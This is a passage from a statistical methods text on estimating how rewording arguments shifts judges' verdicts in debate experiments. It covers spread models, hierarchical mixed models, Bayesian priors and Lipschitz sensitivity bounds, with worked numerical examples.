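Each edit has its own deviation u, usually assumed to be normally distributed. If γ is positive, the mean and the spread are both zero at size zero, so null edits again have no effect.

The three parameters describe different things about the judge:

- β is the consistent push per word. For neutral rewordings it should be near zero. If it isn't, the edits favour one verdict, perhaps because they make the argument clearer or clumsier.
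- τ is the typical size of the deviation for a one-word edit. If β and τ are both zero, rewording doesn't move the judge's verdicts at all.
- γ describes how the deviations grow. If γ = 0, the spread is the same for one word as for twenty. If γ = 0.5, the words behave like independent nudges that partly cancel, so a nine-word edit has three times the spread of a one-word edit. If γ = 1, the spread is proportional to size, as it would be if all the words in an edit pushed the same way.

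When γ is below 1, the typical shift per word is largest for the smallest edits, which matters for a sensitivity bound. Changing the unit of edit size changes τ but not γ. Long edits are more likely to change the meaning by accident, which can raise γ.

Suppose judges accept 120 different arguments with probability 0.50 each. A researcher makes one edit to each argument, 40 of them changing one word, 40 changing four and 40 changing nine, and collects 100 independent verdicts on every version. The true values are β = 0, τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let half the edits of each size shift the log-odds up by exactly one standard deviation and half shift them down by the same amount. On average, the results are:

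| Words changed | Yes rate, upward edits | Yes rate, downward edits | Overall yes rate | Mean squared shift, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.500 | 0.0097 |
| 9 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.500 | 0.0212 |

The overall yes rate is the same at every edit size, so ordinary logistic regression estimates β as zero, with a standard error of about 0.0045. Yet the nine-word edits shift the verdict probability up or down by almost 0.15.

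The last column shows the effect. Its standard errors are about 0.0016, 0.0024 and 0.0034, so the evidence is weak for one-word edits but very strong for nine-word edits. The square roots of the mean squared shifts are 0.050, 0.099 and 0.146, which correspond to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in log-odds. This spread doubles from one word to four and triples from one word to nine, so γ is 0.5, and τ is the one-word value, 0.2.

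Ordinary logistic regression can also mislead in the opposite direction, by finding an effect when the true β is zero. In a real experiment, the upward and downward edits would not balance exactly. If each direction is random, the estimate of β varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.010, more than twice the standard error that the regression gives. As a result, more than a third of experiments produce a "significant" effect.

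The analyst can fit the spread model in two stages, first estimating each edit's log-odds shift and its sampling variance, then running a meta-analysis in which each edit counts as one study. *Design-Indexed Heterogeneity in Meta-Analysis* (2026) gives the general form, where the variance of an estimate is its sampling variance plus the exponential of a linear formula. Using the logarithm of edit size in that formula produces τ · d^γ. The mean part of the model should have no intercept. Null edits have size zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the second stage must exclude them. If several edits share an original, their errors are correlated, so the model needs the full covariance matrix.

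The R packages metafor and glmmTMB can both fit this model, but on different scales. Metafor models the logarithm of the variance, so its coefficient on log size is 2γ. *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026) gives glmmTMB's formula for the logarithm of the standard deviation, so its coefficient is γ. The example above would therefore give 1.0 in metafor and 0.5 in glmmTMB.

A one-stage model works directly on the verdicts and treats u as a random effect whose standard deviation depends on edit size. It copes better with versions that every judge accepts, where the estimated log-odds are infinite. Both approaches, like the noise correction, need at least two verdicts on each edited text. Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues (2018) explain in *Multi-Observation Regression* that no method can learn a variance directly from single observations, but half the squared difference between two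 observations estimates it. In the example, single verdicts on different nine-word edits are indistinguishable from coin tosses. Two verdicts on the same nine-word edit agree 54% of the time instead of 50%, and the spread can be estimated from that excess.

A test of γ = 0 checks whether larger edits have more varied effects, not whether edits have any effect. *Performance of location‑scale models in meta‑analysis* used simulations to compare tests of spread coefficients like γ. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles a variable such as edit size and refits the model, came closest to the intended false-positive rate, while a likelihood-ratio test had the most power. Some of the procedures may fail to converge, so an analyst should name a fallback in advance.

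### Signs of a bad fit

A plot of the estimated shift at each edit size, with error bars and the fitted curve, reveals many problems. For neutral rewordings, the analyst needs a second plot of the corrected root-mean-square shift.

Ceiling effects appear when verdict probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose judges accept an argument with probability 0.80, and each changed word adds 0.4 to the log-odds. At three, six and nine words, the probability is 0.93, 0.98 and 0.99. Plotted as probabilities, these values look like an Emax curve, although the log-odds rise in a straight line. Averages can also mislead. If edits are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of a 0.90 argument by 0.6, its average acceptance falls to 0.887, because the probability has more room to fall than to rise. Ordinary regression would then give a small negative β for popular arguments and a positive one for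 unpopular arguments.

In small samples, ceiling effects can make the fit fail. If judges accept every version of an argument, its intercept goes to infinity and it contributes nothing to β. Zhang, Pradhan and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation*, list the warning signs: an algorithm that doesn't converge, very large coefficients with very large standard errors, and fitted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. They simulated drug trials with 50 patients across five doses. Maximum likelihood failed in 19.3% of the trials and was unstable in another 15.2%. Adding a penalty that pulls the fitted probabilities away from 0 and 1 eliminated the failures and left 0.2% of the trials unstable. With 200 patients, maximum likelihood failed in 0.6% of the trials. An analyst who averages shifts in probability should still include arguments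 that everyone accepts, since leaving them out makes judges look more sensitive than they are.

One argument with a very large edit can also determine the fitted curve. If nine arguments have five-word edits with no effect, a tenth has a 30-word edit that adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and all the estimates are equally precise, the fitted β is 0.04 per word. Without the tenth argument, it is zero. Refitting the model with each argument left out in turn shows this, and the paper should report the range of estimates. In the spread model, a single extreme edit can inflate τ or γ in the same way. If many deviations are more than three times their fitted standard deviation, the normal distribution describes the tails poorly.

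With too few distinct sizes, several curves fit equally well. For example, data from only originals and five-word edits cannot distinguish a straight line from any other shape. The EMA opinion requires at least four distinct doses for fitting a curve, including placebo, and at least three for testing whether a response exists. It also records a rule of thumb of four to seven active doses over more than a tenfold range, which edits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 words would meet. However, in the FDA's review, spreading the same number of patients over more doses reduced the power to detect an effect, so extra sizes help mainly when the goal is to determine the curve's shape.

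A jump at the smallest edit breaks the assumption that the curve starts from zero. Suppose edits of one, three and nine words all add 0.20 to the log-odds. A line through zero predicts 0.03, 0.09 and 0.26, which is too low for the first two edits and too high for the third. In the spread model, a γ near zero indicates a jump. The analyst can test for a jump by adding a term that equals 1 for every edited version and 0 for every original. A jump may mean that judges react to any change, or it may come from how the researcher made the edits, for example if a language model polished the whole text while replacing one word. An Emax curve with a very small ED50 would look the same as a jump, and the analyst could distinguish the two only by testing smaller edits, which is impossible if one word is already the smallest edit.

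Extrapolation is the hardest failure to spot because the data contain no sign of it. At nine words, the Emax curve with a maximum of 0.8 and an ED50 of three words gives 0.60, while a straight line fitted to its values at one, three and nine words gives 0.67. For a 40-word edit to an evenly contested argument, the Emax curve predicts a verdict probability of 0.68 and the line predicts 0.95. According to the EMA opinion, the developers of MCP-Mod advise against extrapolating. This caution also applies below the smallest tested size, particularly for embedding distances. A plotted curve should therefore cover only the range of sizes tested in the experiment.

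## Modelling differences between judges, arguments and edits

In most experiments each judge reads many arguments, and many judges read each argument. Ordinary logistic regression treats all the verdicts as independent, which makes its estimates look more certain than they are.

Suppose 600 judges each read the same ten arguments, half in the original version and half in an edited one, and accept about half of what they read. Across all arguments of this kind the edits have no effect on average, but the shift for a single argument varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the 6,000 verdicts were independent, the standard error of the average shift would be 0.013. But the ten arguments are themselves a sample, which adds a standard error of 0.15/√10, or 0.047, and brings the total to about 0.049. An analyst who assumes independence and tests at the 5% level will therefore find a "significant"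 shift in about 60% of such experiments. Recruiting 6,000 judges would lower the standard error calculated under independence to 0.004, but the true one only to 0.048.

Having few judges causes the same problem. When ten experts read 600 arguments, the differences between those ten people limit what the study can establish about experts in general. *LearnLM* (2024), which evaluated a version of Google's Gemini model for teaching, had experts assess each AI system several times and used hierarchical regressions, the kind of model described below, to avoid overstating the certainty of its results.

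### Arguments as a sample

The *fixed-items error* is treating the arguments in a study as if they were the only ones of interest. Clark argued against it in a 1973 critique of how language researchers used statistics. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that analyses are substantially biased when they ignore variation among either participants or stimuli. Wolsiefer writes in a paper on implicit measures that, if the items vary, a result carries over to new participants "only if the exact same stimuli are used".

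The error has persisted. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) wrote in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that brain-imaging studies universally made this error.

A paper can limit its conclusion to ten particular arguments, provided it says so. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency, separates an AI system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates for the larger population need wider intervals, and two systems can differ significantly on the benchmark questions without differing significantly on that population. Debate researchers usually want to know about arguments that nobody has written yet, so they need the wider intervals.

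In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) objects to the whole approach. He argues that researchers should choose stimuli to ensure that an effect has the cause they propose, that five to ten carefully chosen stimuli are often enough, and that consistent results across them matter most. One study he reanalysed reported that striking a power pose made no difference to how often people chose Black partners for a task (23% against 22%). For individual photographs, the pose raised or lowered the rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and for one man the rate changed from 47% to 13%. Sampling noise inflates that average, but about half the photographs individually showed a significant effect.

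His advice suits an experiment on why a certain kind of edit works, such as one testing whether confident wording persuades judges. A claim that verdicts are stable across a class of arguments still needs a large sample from that class. Because researchers rarely draw arguments at random, the claim applies only to arguments like the ones they picked.

### Building the model

The logistic model from the previous section has an intercept for each argument and one slope β for edit size. The hierarchical version adds terms for everything that recurs in the data:

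1. Judges differ in how readily they say yes, so each judge j gets an intercept b(j). The argument intercepts become an average α plus a deviation a(i). Judges and arguments are *crossed*, meaning that any judge can read any argument.
2. Edits may affect some judges more than others, and some arguments more than others. A *random slope* allows for this by adding a deviation h(j) for the judge and g(i) for the argument to the average slope β.
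3. As in the spread model, each edit has its own deviation u(i, v), which is zero for the original text. Edits are *nested* in arguments, because each belongs to only one.

The full equation is

log-odds of p(i, v, j) = α + a(i) + b(j) + [β + g(i) + h(j)] · d(i, v) + u(i, v).

The model assumes that each kind of deviation follows a normal distribution with mean zero. It estimates the standard deviations σ_a, σ_b, σ_g, σ_h and τ (for u), plus one correlation between intercept and slope for judges and another for arguments. In R's lme4 package the formula is

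`verdict ~ 1 + size + (1 + size | judge) + (1 + size | argument) + (0 + edited | argument:version)`

with a binomial family. The variable "edited" is 1 for edited versions and 0 for originals. Replacing it with the square root of size makes the spread of edit effects grow with edit size.

An edit size of zero should mean no edit, so that the intercepts describe the original text. Subtracting the mean from edit size, as analysts often do with predictors, would make the intercepts describe an average edit instead. Dividing edit size by ten leaves zero unchanged and often helps the software converge.

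The size of an edit can be any of the measures discussed earlier. *Sensory sharpening and semantic prediction errors unify competing models of predictive processing*, a study of speech comprehension, predicted people's word choices from a similarity between embeddings and let the slope for similarity vary between participants.

If a judge reads two versions of one argument, that judge's stable opinion of the argument affects both verdicts, so the model also needs the term `(1 | judge:argument)`. A term for one judge's reaction to one edit requires repeated readings, for the reasons given in the discussion of trial-to-trial noise. Each argument should have at least two edits, because with only one, the argument slope and the edit deviation are almost impossible to tell apart.

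### What the variances mean

| Standard deviation | Consequence if it is large |
|---|---|
| Judge intercept, σ_b | The shift for the whole population is smaller than a typical judge's |
| Argument intercept, σ_a | Many originals start close to 0 or 1, with little room to shift in one direction |
| Judge slope, σ_h | The average is a poor guide to how one expert will react |
| Argument slope, σ_g | The result depends heavily on which arguments the researcher chose |
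| Edit, τ | A debater can gain by trying several wordings of the same length |

Suppose the estimates are β = 0.05 per word, σ_g = 0.04, σ_h = 0.03 and τ = 0.30. A five-word edit then adds 0.25 to the log-odds of a yes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between arguments, 0.15 between judges and 0.30 between edits. Variances add, so the total standard deviation for a new judge, argument and edit is √(0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.09), or 0.39. Although the average edit raises the chance of a yes, about a quarter of such edits would lower it.

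In this example, edits account for 59% of the variance, arguments for 26% and judges for 15%. The slope β alone does not show how much a debater could gain by choosing among wordings of the same length. Testing ten such wordings on a judge and keeping the best would add about 0.46 log-odds on average compared with a random wording, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.61.

Published studies often omit these variances. Trott and Rivière (2024), in *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, had GPT-4 rewrite 100 texts to be easier or harder to read. Each of 59 people then rated about 50 texts and never saw two versions of the same text. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.48 for the easier versions, 3.97 for the originals and 2.50 for the harder ones. The analysis used a mixed model of this kind, but the paper reports only the average effects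 and their significance, so readers can't tell how much the rewriting's effect varied from text to text.

### How many random slopes to include

Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily advised researchers in 2013 to "keep it maximal" by including every random slope the design allows. Leaving out a slope that really varies produces false positives, as in the example with ten arguments.

The argument against maximal models is that they often have more parameters than the data can support. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed an experiment in which 56 people each responded to 32 items. The maximal model had 72 variance and correlation parameters besides the residual variance. It converged after 39,004 iterations and its estimates looked reasonable, but a closer check showed that the data supported only about half of its dimensions. The final model kept three variances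 and one correlation. Both models led to the same conclusions about average effects, and the same was true for the other experiments the paper reanalysed.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, used simulations to measure how much power the maximal model loses. They generated response times for 50 people and 20 items, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds between two conditions that was the same for every person and item. The maximal model detected the difference in 36% of runs and the model with intercepts only in 46%. When there was no true difference, the maximal model gave false positives in 3.0% of runs, below the intended 5%. They recommend dropping terms as long as the fit doesn't become clearly worse. This recovered much of the lost power when the slopes varied little, and it almost always kept the maximal model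 when they varied a lot.

Barr and his co-authors had seen a similar loss of power in their own simulations and considered it negligible. Bates and colleagues reply that those simulations used unrealistically large effects and correlations.

The dispute matters less for argument edits than it might seem, because with edit size as the only predictor, the maximal model has seven variance and correlation parameters instead of 72. The slope variances are also results of interest here, whereas researchers in the disputed experiments included them mostly to get the right standard errors. Matuschek and colleagues themselves want researchers to stop treating these variances as a nuisance. An analyst who drops the argument slope because it isn't significant in effect reports that edits work equally well on every argument. Bates and colleagues warn against that reading, since a term can be non-significant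 because there are too few data.

It therefore makes sense to keep both slopes and the edit term, and to simplify only if the software can't fit the model. The analyst should write down the order in which to drop terms before seeing any verdicts. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, listed seven terms in the order it would drop them, starting with those least central to its hypotheses. For edits, the analyst can drop the correlations first (in lme4, by writing `||` instead of `|`), then the judge slope.

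### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model estimates each edit's effect partly from its own verdicts and partly from all the other edits. This is *partial pooling*. The weight on an edit's own data is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error of its own estimate.

Suppose edits of a certain size add 0.10 to the log-odds on average, with τ = 0.30. For one of them, 10 of 20 judges accept the original and 16 of another 20 accept the edited version. The raw estimate is 1.39 in log-odds, and its sampling variance is 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/16 + 1/4, or 0.51. The weight is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.51) = 0.15, so the pooled estimate is

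0.15 × 1.39 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.29.

The edit now appears to raise the verdict probability from 0.50 to 0.57 instead of 0.80. With ten times as many verdicts and the same proportions, the weight would be 0.64 and the probability 0.71. The correction is large for the small sample because, when an edit stands out after 40 verdicts, chance usually accounts for part of its apparent effect.

However, pooled estimates vary less than the true effects. With w = 0.15, their standard deviation is about 0.12 when that of the true effects is 0.30. An analyst who counts how many pooled estimates exceed a tolerance will therefore count too few. The analyst should instead estimate the share of edits that exceed the tolerance from the fitted distribution of effects, or from draws that include each edit's remaining uncertainty.

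Pooling also assumes that effects are normally distributed, but Simonsohn points out that they need not fall symmetrically around their mean. An average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30 would also fit a population in which nine edits in ten have no effect and the tenth adds 1.0. Under the normal model, an effect of 1.0 or more occurs about once in 740 edits, but in this population a debater looking for effective wordings would find one after about ten tries. Plotting the raw shifts in order of size, next to the spread that noise alone would produce, helps to reveal a small group of highly effective edits.

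### Priors in terms of probability

Bayesian fitting requires a *prior* for each parameter, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Fitting produces a *posterior* distribution, which software represents as several thousand draws, each a complete set of parameter values.

The UK AI Security Institute has promoted this approach for testing AI systems. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a framework of hierarchical Bayesian models for data in which answers are grouped by question, questions by benchmark, and benchmarks by domain. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 0.47 and 0.84. A plain average over all the answers would be about 0.78, close to the reasoning accuracy because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate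 of overall performance was midway between the two domains' accuracies and had a much wider interval.

They suggest mildly informative priors, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for average log-odds. This is reasonable for an intercept, because it implies a 95% chance that the verdict probability is between 0.12 and 0.88. It would be a bad prior for a slope per word, because the effect of a ten-word edit on the log-odds would then have a standard deviation of 10. In about 65% of draws from the prior, such an edit would move a verdict probability of 0.5 to below 0.01 or above 0.99.

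Translating each prior into probabilities exposes such mistakes. The following priors would be a reasonable start for edits of up to about ten words. A half-normal distribution is a normal distribution restricted to positive values.

| Parameter | Prior | Meaning for an argument at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β, per word | Normal(0, 0.1) | With 95% probability, ten words shift it by less than 0.38 |
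| Intercept SDs σ_a, σ_b | HalfNormal(1) | At the median, 95% of judges fall between 0.21 and 0.79 |
| Slope SDs σ_g, σ_h, per word | HalfNormal(0.05) | At the median, one SD is worth 0.08 over ten words |
| Edit SD τ | HalfNormal(0.5) | At the median, one SD is worth 0.08 |

Some of the HiBayES examples use a HalfNormal(0.1) prior for differences between systems, domains or benchmarks. The two domains in the Claude example each lie about 0.9 log-odds from their midpoint, much further than is likely under this prior, but thousands of answers were enough to override it. A dozen judges giving a few verdicts each might not be enough, and the analyst would then underestimate how much judges differ.

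Priors that look sensible one at a time can still be implausible together, so Luettgau and colleagues recommend a *prior predictive check*. The analyst draws a set of parameters from the priors, simulates verdicts for the planned judges and arguments, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If many of the simulated experiments contain judges who accept everything, or one-word edits that shift verdicts by 0.40, the priors are too wide. Refitting the model to the real data with priors twice as wide shows how much the conclusions depend on the priors.

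The analyst also has to check that the sampling worked. HiBayES runs four separate chains of draws, each with 2,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 to 4,000 steps that it keeps. R-hat, a statistic that compares the chains, should be close to 1.00 for every parameter, and the software should report few or no "divergences", which are warnings that it failed to explore part of the distribution.

In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for claims about stability. If the interval is 0.55 to 0.65 for an original text and 0.40 to 0.80 for its edited version, the two count as equivalent, even though a shift of 0.15 in either direction fits both intervals. Calculating the shift in every posterior draw is better. If the shift stays within the tolerance in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, the probability that the edit is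 tolerable is 90%.

A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark of multi-step tasks. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The study implements its models in the HiBayES package, so it isn't an independent test of that framework. By contrast, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) stays with conventional confidence intervals, though it acknowledges that Bayesian inference is more principled in small studies.

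The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software takes logs from Inspect, the institute's tool for testing AI systems, as input, so human verdicts would need converting. The R package brms accepts the formula above directly, with a Bernoulli family. *Bayesian linear mixed models using Stan* (Sorensen and Vasishth, 2015) is a tutorial for readers who prefer to write the model out in full.

### When a variance estimate is zero

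Software that uses maximum likelihood, such as lme4, sometimes reports a variance of exactly zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. A variance of zero means that the estimates varied no more than expected from noise alone, which can easily happen when the true variance is positive. Suppose slopes differ between arguments with a standard deviation of 0.04 per word, and an experiment estimates ten of them with a standard error of 0.08 each. Maximum likelihood then gives a variance of exactly zero in about 47% of such experiments.

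This makes the standard error of the average slope only slightly too small (0.025 instead of 0.028). It distorts claims about new arguments more, because the fitted model now predicts the same slope for all of them.

A Bayesian fit avoids an estimate of exactly zero because the posterior covers a range of positive values. The analyst can report an upper bound, for example that σ_g is below 0.09 with 95% probability. That bound may depend heavily on the prior, so the paper should state the prior next to the result. Bates and colleagues found that a Bayesian version of their maximal model supported the same few variances as their simplified model. They advise anyone who needs to know a particular variance to collect more data, which for σ_g means more arguments.

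### From one judge to the population

The slope β in a hierarchical model describes the shift in an individual judge's log-odds. The population's log-odds shift less, as in the earlier example with two groups of judges, and the difference grows with σ_b.

For judges who follow a normal distribution, a common shortcut gives the size of the gap. The logistic curve is close to a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.70. Averaging over judges widens that curve to √(1.70² + σ_b²) and flattens the slope in proportion:

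population slope ≈ β · 1.70 / √(1.70² + σ_b²).

With β = 1.0 and σ_b = 1.5, this gives 1.70/2.27, or about 0.75. Averaging the probabilities numerically gives 0.71 for an edit that starts from an even split, so the approximation is slightly too high. A typical judge's probability shifts by 0.23, and the population average shifts by 0.17.

Many analysts report the larger number by accident. When they ask the software for a prediction that ignores the random effects (`re.form = NA` in lme4), it sets every deviation to zero and returns the probability for a typical judge. To get the shift for a randomly drawn judge, the analyst has to average predictions:

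1. Take one posterior draw of all the parameters.
2. Simulate a few thousand judges from the fitted distribution, drawing each one's intercept and slope together so that their correlation is kept.
3. For each edit, calculate every judge's probability of a yes on the original and on the edited version, and average the differences. This gives the shift Δ(i, v).
4. Summarize the shifts across edits with the chosen quantity, such as the root-mean-square shift.
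5. Repeat for the other draws. The middle 95% of the results is the interval to report.

Any summary that ignores the sign of a shift has to be computed after the averaging over judges in step 3. Otherwise it will describe individual judges instead of a randomly drawn judge.

To draw conclusions about the arguments in the experiment, the analyst uses their estimated intercepts, slopes and edit deviations from each draw. If the conclusions are about new arguments, the analyst must also simulate arguments and edits in step 2. When one expert will decide every question, the analyst uses that expert's own intercept and slope instead of simulating judges. Partial pooling will have pulled these estimates towards the average of the other judges if the expert gave only a few verdicts.

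## Bounding the judge's sensitivity, with uncertainty

A fitted model describes how much edits of a given size usually shift verdicts. Debate theory also requires a worst-case limit, because a debater who finds one unusual edit can use it repeatedly. The *sensitivity bound* L must therefore satisfy |Δ| ≤ L · d for every edit in the stated set, including untested ones.

In *Lipschitz Interpolation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) call the smallest number that satisfies the bound a function's best Lipschitz constant. This number was easy to find for the six edits with known shifts, but an experimenter has only noisy estimates of the shifts for a sample of edits.

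### Stating the set of edits

A bound over all possible edits is uninformative. Suppose careful judges have a 0.95 probability of accepting the claim that a bridge is safe, and a 0.05 probability after someone inserts "not". This one-word edit shifts the probability by −0.90, so L must be at least 0.90 per word. But L = 1 per word holds for any judge, because a probability cannot move by more than 1 and no edit is smaller than one word. The bound over all edits therefore lies between 0.90 and 1 for careful judges, though it could be lower for judges who miss the "not".

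The same thing happens with other measures of edit size. If every two different texts are at least 0.05 apart, L = 1/0.05 = 20 always works.

A useful bound needs a narrower set of edits, such as synonym swaps that change one to ten words and preserve the meaning. A researcher can make any judge look stable by dropping edits that moved the verdict a long way, on the grounds that they "must have changed the meaning".

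Even then, the bound is informative only when L · d is below 1. With L = 0.04 per word, it rules out no shift for edits of 25 words or more.

A straight-line bound is also looser than necessary when the smallest edits produce the largest shift per word. Suppose the largest shifts are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for edits of one, four and nine words. A bound that covers the one-word edits needs L = 0.05, which allows a shift of 0.45 at nine words. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (Calliess, 2017) uses the more general form |Δ| ≤ L · d^α, with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and L = 0.05, the limit at nine words is 0.15. Raising a distance to the power α preserves the triangle inequality, so the new bound still works for a series of edits. *Exploring Nonlinear Distance Metrics for Lipschitz Constant Estimation in Lower Bound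 Construction* (Almasi, Anahideh and Rosenberger, 2024) recommends nonlinear distances of this kind for optimisation problems with sparse data. The analyst should fix α in advance or estimate it from a pilot study.

### Why the largest observed slope fails

Sampling noise tends to inflate the obvious estimate of L, the largest slope in the data. Suppose a researcher tests 100 edits, each of size 0.05, and collects 20 verdicts on each original and 20 on each edited version. Judges accept every version with probability 0.50, so all the true slopes are zero. The largest observed difference in acceptance rate between an original and its edited version will average about 0.43. Dividing by 0.05 gives an apparent slope of 8.6, nearly half the upper bound of 20 that holds for any judge because acceptance probabilities can differ by at most 1.

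Testing more edits makes the estimate worse, because the largest chance difference grows with the number of edits. With 1,000 edits, the apparent slope averages 10.6. Smaller edits also make the estimate worse. With 100 edits of size 0.01, the apparent slope is about 43.

Without noise, the estimate is usually too low rather than too high, because the largest slope in a sample can never exceed the largest slope in the whole set. Calliess points out both problems and expects the estimate to grow without limit as noisy observations get closer together.

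### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If one edit has a slope of 0.05 per word, the steepest slope is at least 0.05. But even if 300 tested edits all have slopes below 0.01, an untested one could have a slope of 0.50. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states the general rule that the data can give a lower confidence bound on the steepest slope, but not an upper bound unless the researcher samples every point.

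For each candidate constant λ, Keslin's method finds the function that passes closest to the observed averages without being steeper than λ anywhere. The distance from the data is the sum of the gaps at all the sampled points, each measured in standard errors. If this distance is larger than noise would explain, the method rejects λ as too small. The lower bound is the smallest λ that the method does not reject.

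Suppose 56% of 400 judges accept the original text, and 44% of another 400 accept a version with five words changed. Each share has a standard error of 0.0248. If noise is the only source of misfit, the gaps between the two observed shares and their true values add up to more than 3.16 standard errors in only 5% of experiments. Noise can therefore account for at most 3.16 × 0.0248, or 0.078, of the observed difference of 0.12. The remaining 0.042 gives a slope of at least 0.042/5, or about 0.008 per word, with 95% confidence.

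Keslin proves that this bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows, if the noise is normally distributed and the inputs span a compact range. Averages of 400 verdicts are close enough to normal. Covering the range of inputs is much harder, because a 600-word argument with five synonyms for each word allows 3,000 one-word swaps and about 4.5 million two-word swaps.

He also suggests lowering the confidence level, which raises the bound and makes it more likely to exceed the true constant. In a small study, this gives a larger number but no new evidence about untested edits. Anyone claiming that judges are stable needs an upper limit, which requires an assumption about those edits.

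### Estimators from engineering

Engineers who design controllers and optimisers often need a Lipschitz constant for a function they can only sample. Almasi and colleagues divide the methods into analytical ones, which derive an upper bound from known properties of the function, and data-driven ones, which start from the largest observed ratio of output change to input change. We have no formula for how a human judge reaches a verdict, so the data-driven methods are the natural choice.

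**Subtracting the noise.** Calliess's estimator is known as LACKI, after the title of his paper. It subtracts an allowance λ from each observed difference before dividing:

L̂ = max (|observed difference| − λ) / d,

with zero as the minimum. If no observation is ever off by more than e, an allowance of 2e guarantees that noise cannot push the estimate above the true constant. In one of Calliess's examples, where the noise reached 0.5 in either direction, the estimated constant was 128 with no allowance and 2.4 with the correct one.

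Chance error in a share of verdicts has no useful guaranteed limit, since 20 undecided judges could all say yes. The analyst can instead subtract an allowance that chance error rarely exceeds. With 100 edits and 400 verdicts per version, the chance errors in all 100 differences stay within about 0.12 in 95% of experiments. A five-word edit with an observed shift of 0.20 then gives a lower bound on sensitivity of (0.20 − 0.12)/5, or 0.016 per word. With 20 verdicts per version, the allowance rises to 0.55 and the same edit gives a lower bound of zero.

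*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) extends the formula to errors in the inputs by also adding an allowance to the distance. If the recorded size of the five-word edit could be off by one word, the estimate falls from 0.08/5 (0.016) to 0.08/6 (about 0.013).

Both allowances lower the estimate. Calliess calls his method lazy because it returns the smallest constant consistent with the data. The method is therefore reasonable for showing that judges are sensitive, but not for showing that they are stable.

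Huang (2023) says in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* that few existing estimators are guaranteed to converge. Huang's alternative, LCLS, divides the inputs into cells, fits a least-squares regression in each and takes the steepest fitted slope, so errors partly cancel within a cell and the analyst doesn't need to know how large the noise can get. Huang proves that the amount of data LCLS needs grows at the best possible rate as the required accuracy increases.

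Even at the best possible rate, halving the error in the estimated steepest slope of a smooth function of m inputs takes roughly 2^(m+4) times as much data. The factor is 32 with one input and 128 with three. The cells have to be half as wide, which leaves fewer observations in each one and a shorter distance over which to measure the slope.

Another method shows the same dependence on the number of inputs. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) studies how many samples it takes to overestimate the Lipschitz constant. It bounds the probability of failure by 3 · exp(−nκδ^(2m−1)), for n samples, m inputs, a tolerance δ and a constant κ that depends on m. With δ = 0.1, going from one input to three multiplies the required sample by 10,000, if κ stays the same. The result also relies on an assumption about where the function is steepest.

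Texts have no obvious cells, but an analyst could treat each combination of an argument and a kind of edit as a cell, then fit one slope in each cell to edits of several sizes. Averaging over edits reduces noise, but it also hides the edit with the largest effect per word. If nine of ten five-word edits have no effect and the tenth shifts the verdict probability by 0.25, their average slope is 0.005 per word, while the steepest is 0.05.

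Extreme-value methods estimate a maximum that lies beyond the sample. If the distribution of the largest values from big batches settles into a stable form, that form must belong to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper endpoint, which serves as the estimate of the steepest slope. In 1996, Wood and Zhang applied this method to slopes between pairs of points for functions of one variable.

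Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adapted it to image classifiers in a score called CLEVER. They drew 500 batches of 1,024 points around each image and calculated the classifier's gradient (its local slope) at each point. To estimate the constant, they fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest gradients from each batch. Dividing the classifier's margin by this estimate gives a distance within which no change to the image should alter its label. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes the same procedure in its section on extreme-value methods.

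Researchers can check such a score by attacking the classifier. If an attack changes the label at a shorter distance than the score, the estimated constant was too low. For one small network, an attack aimed at random wrong labels succeeded with an average change of 0.37. Wood and Zhang's method had estimated the safe distance at 2.50, nearly seven times as far, while CLEVER estimated it at 0.15.

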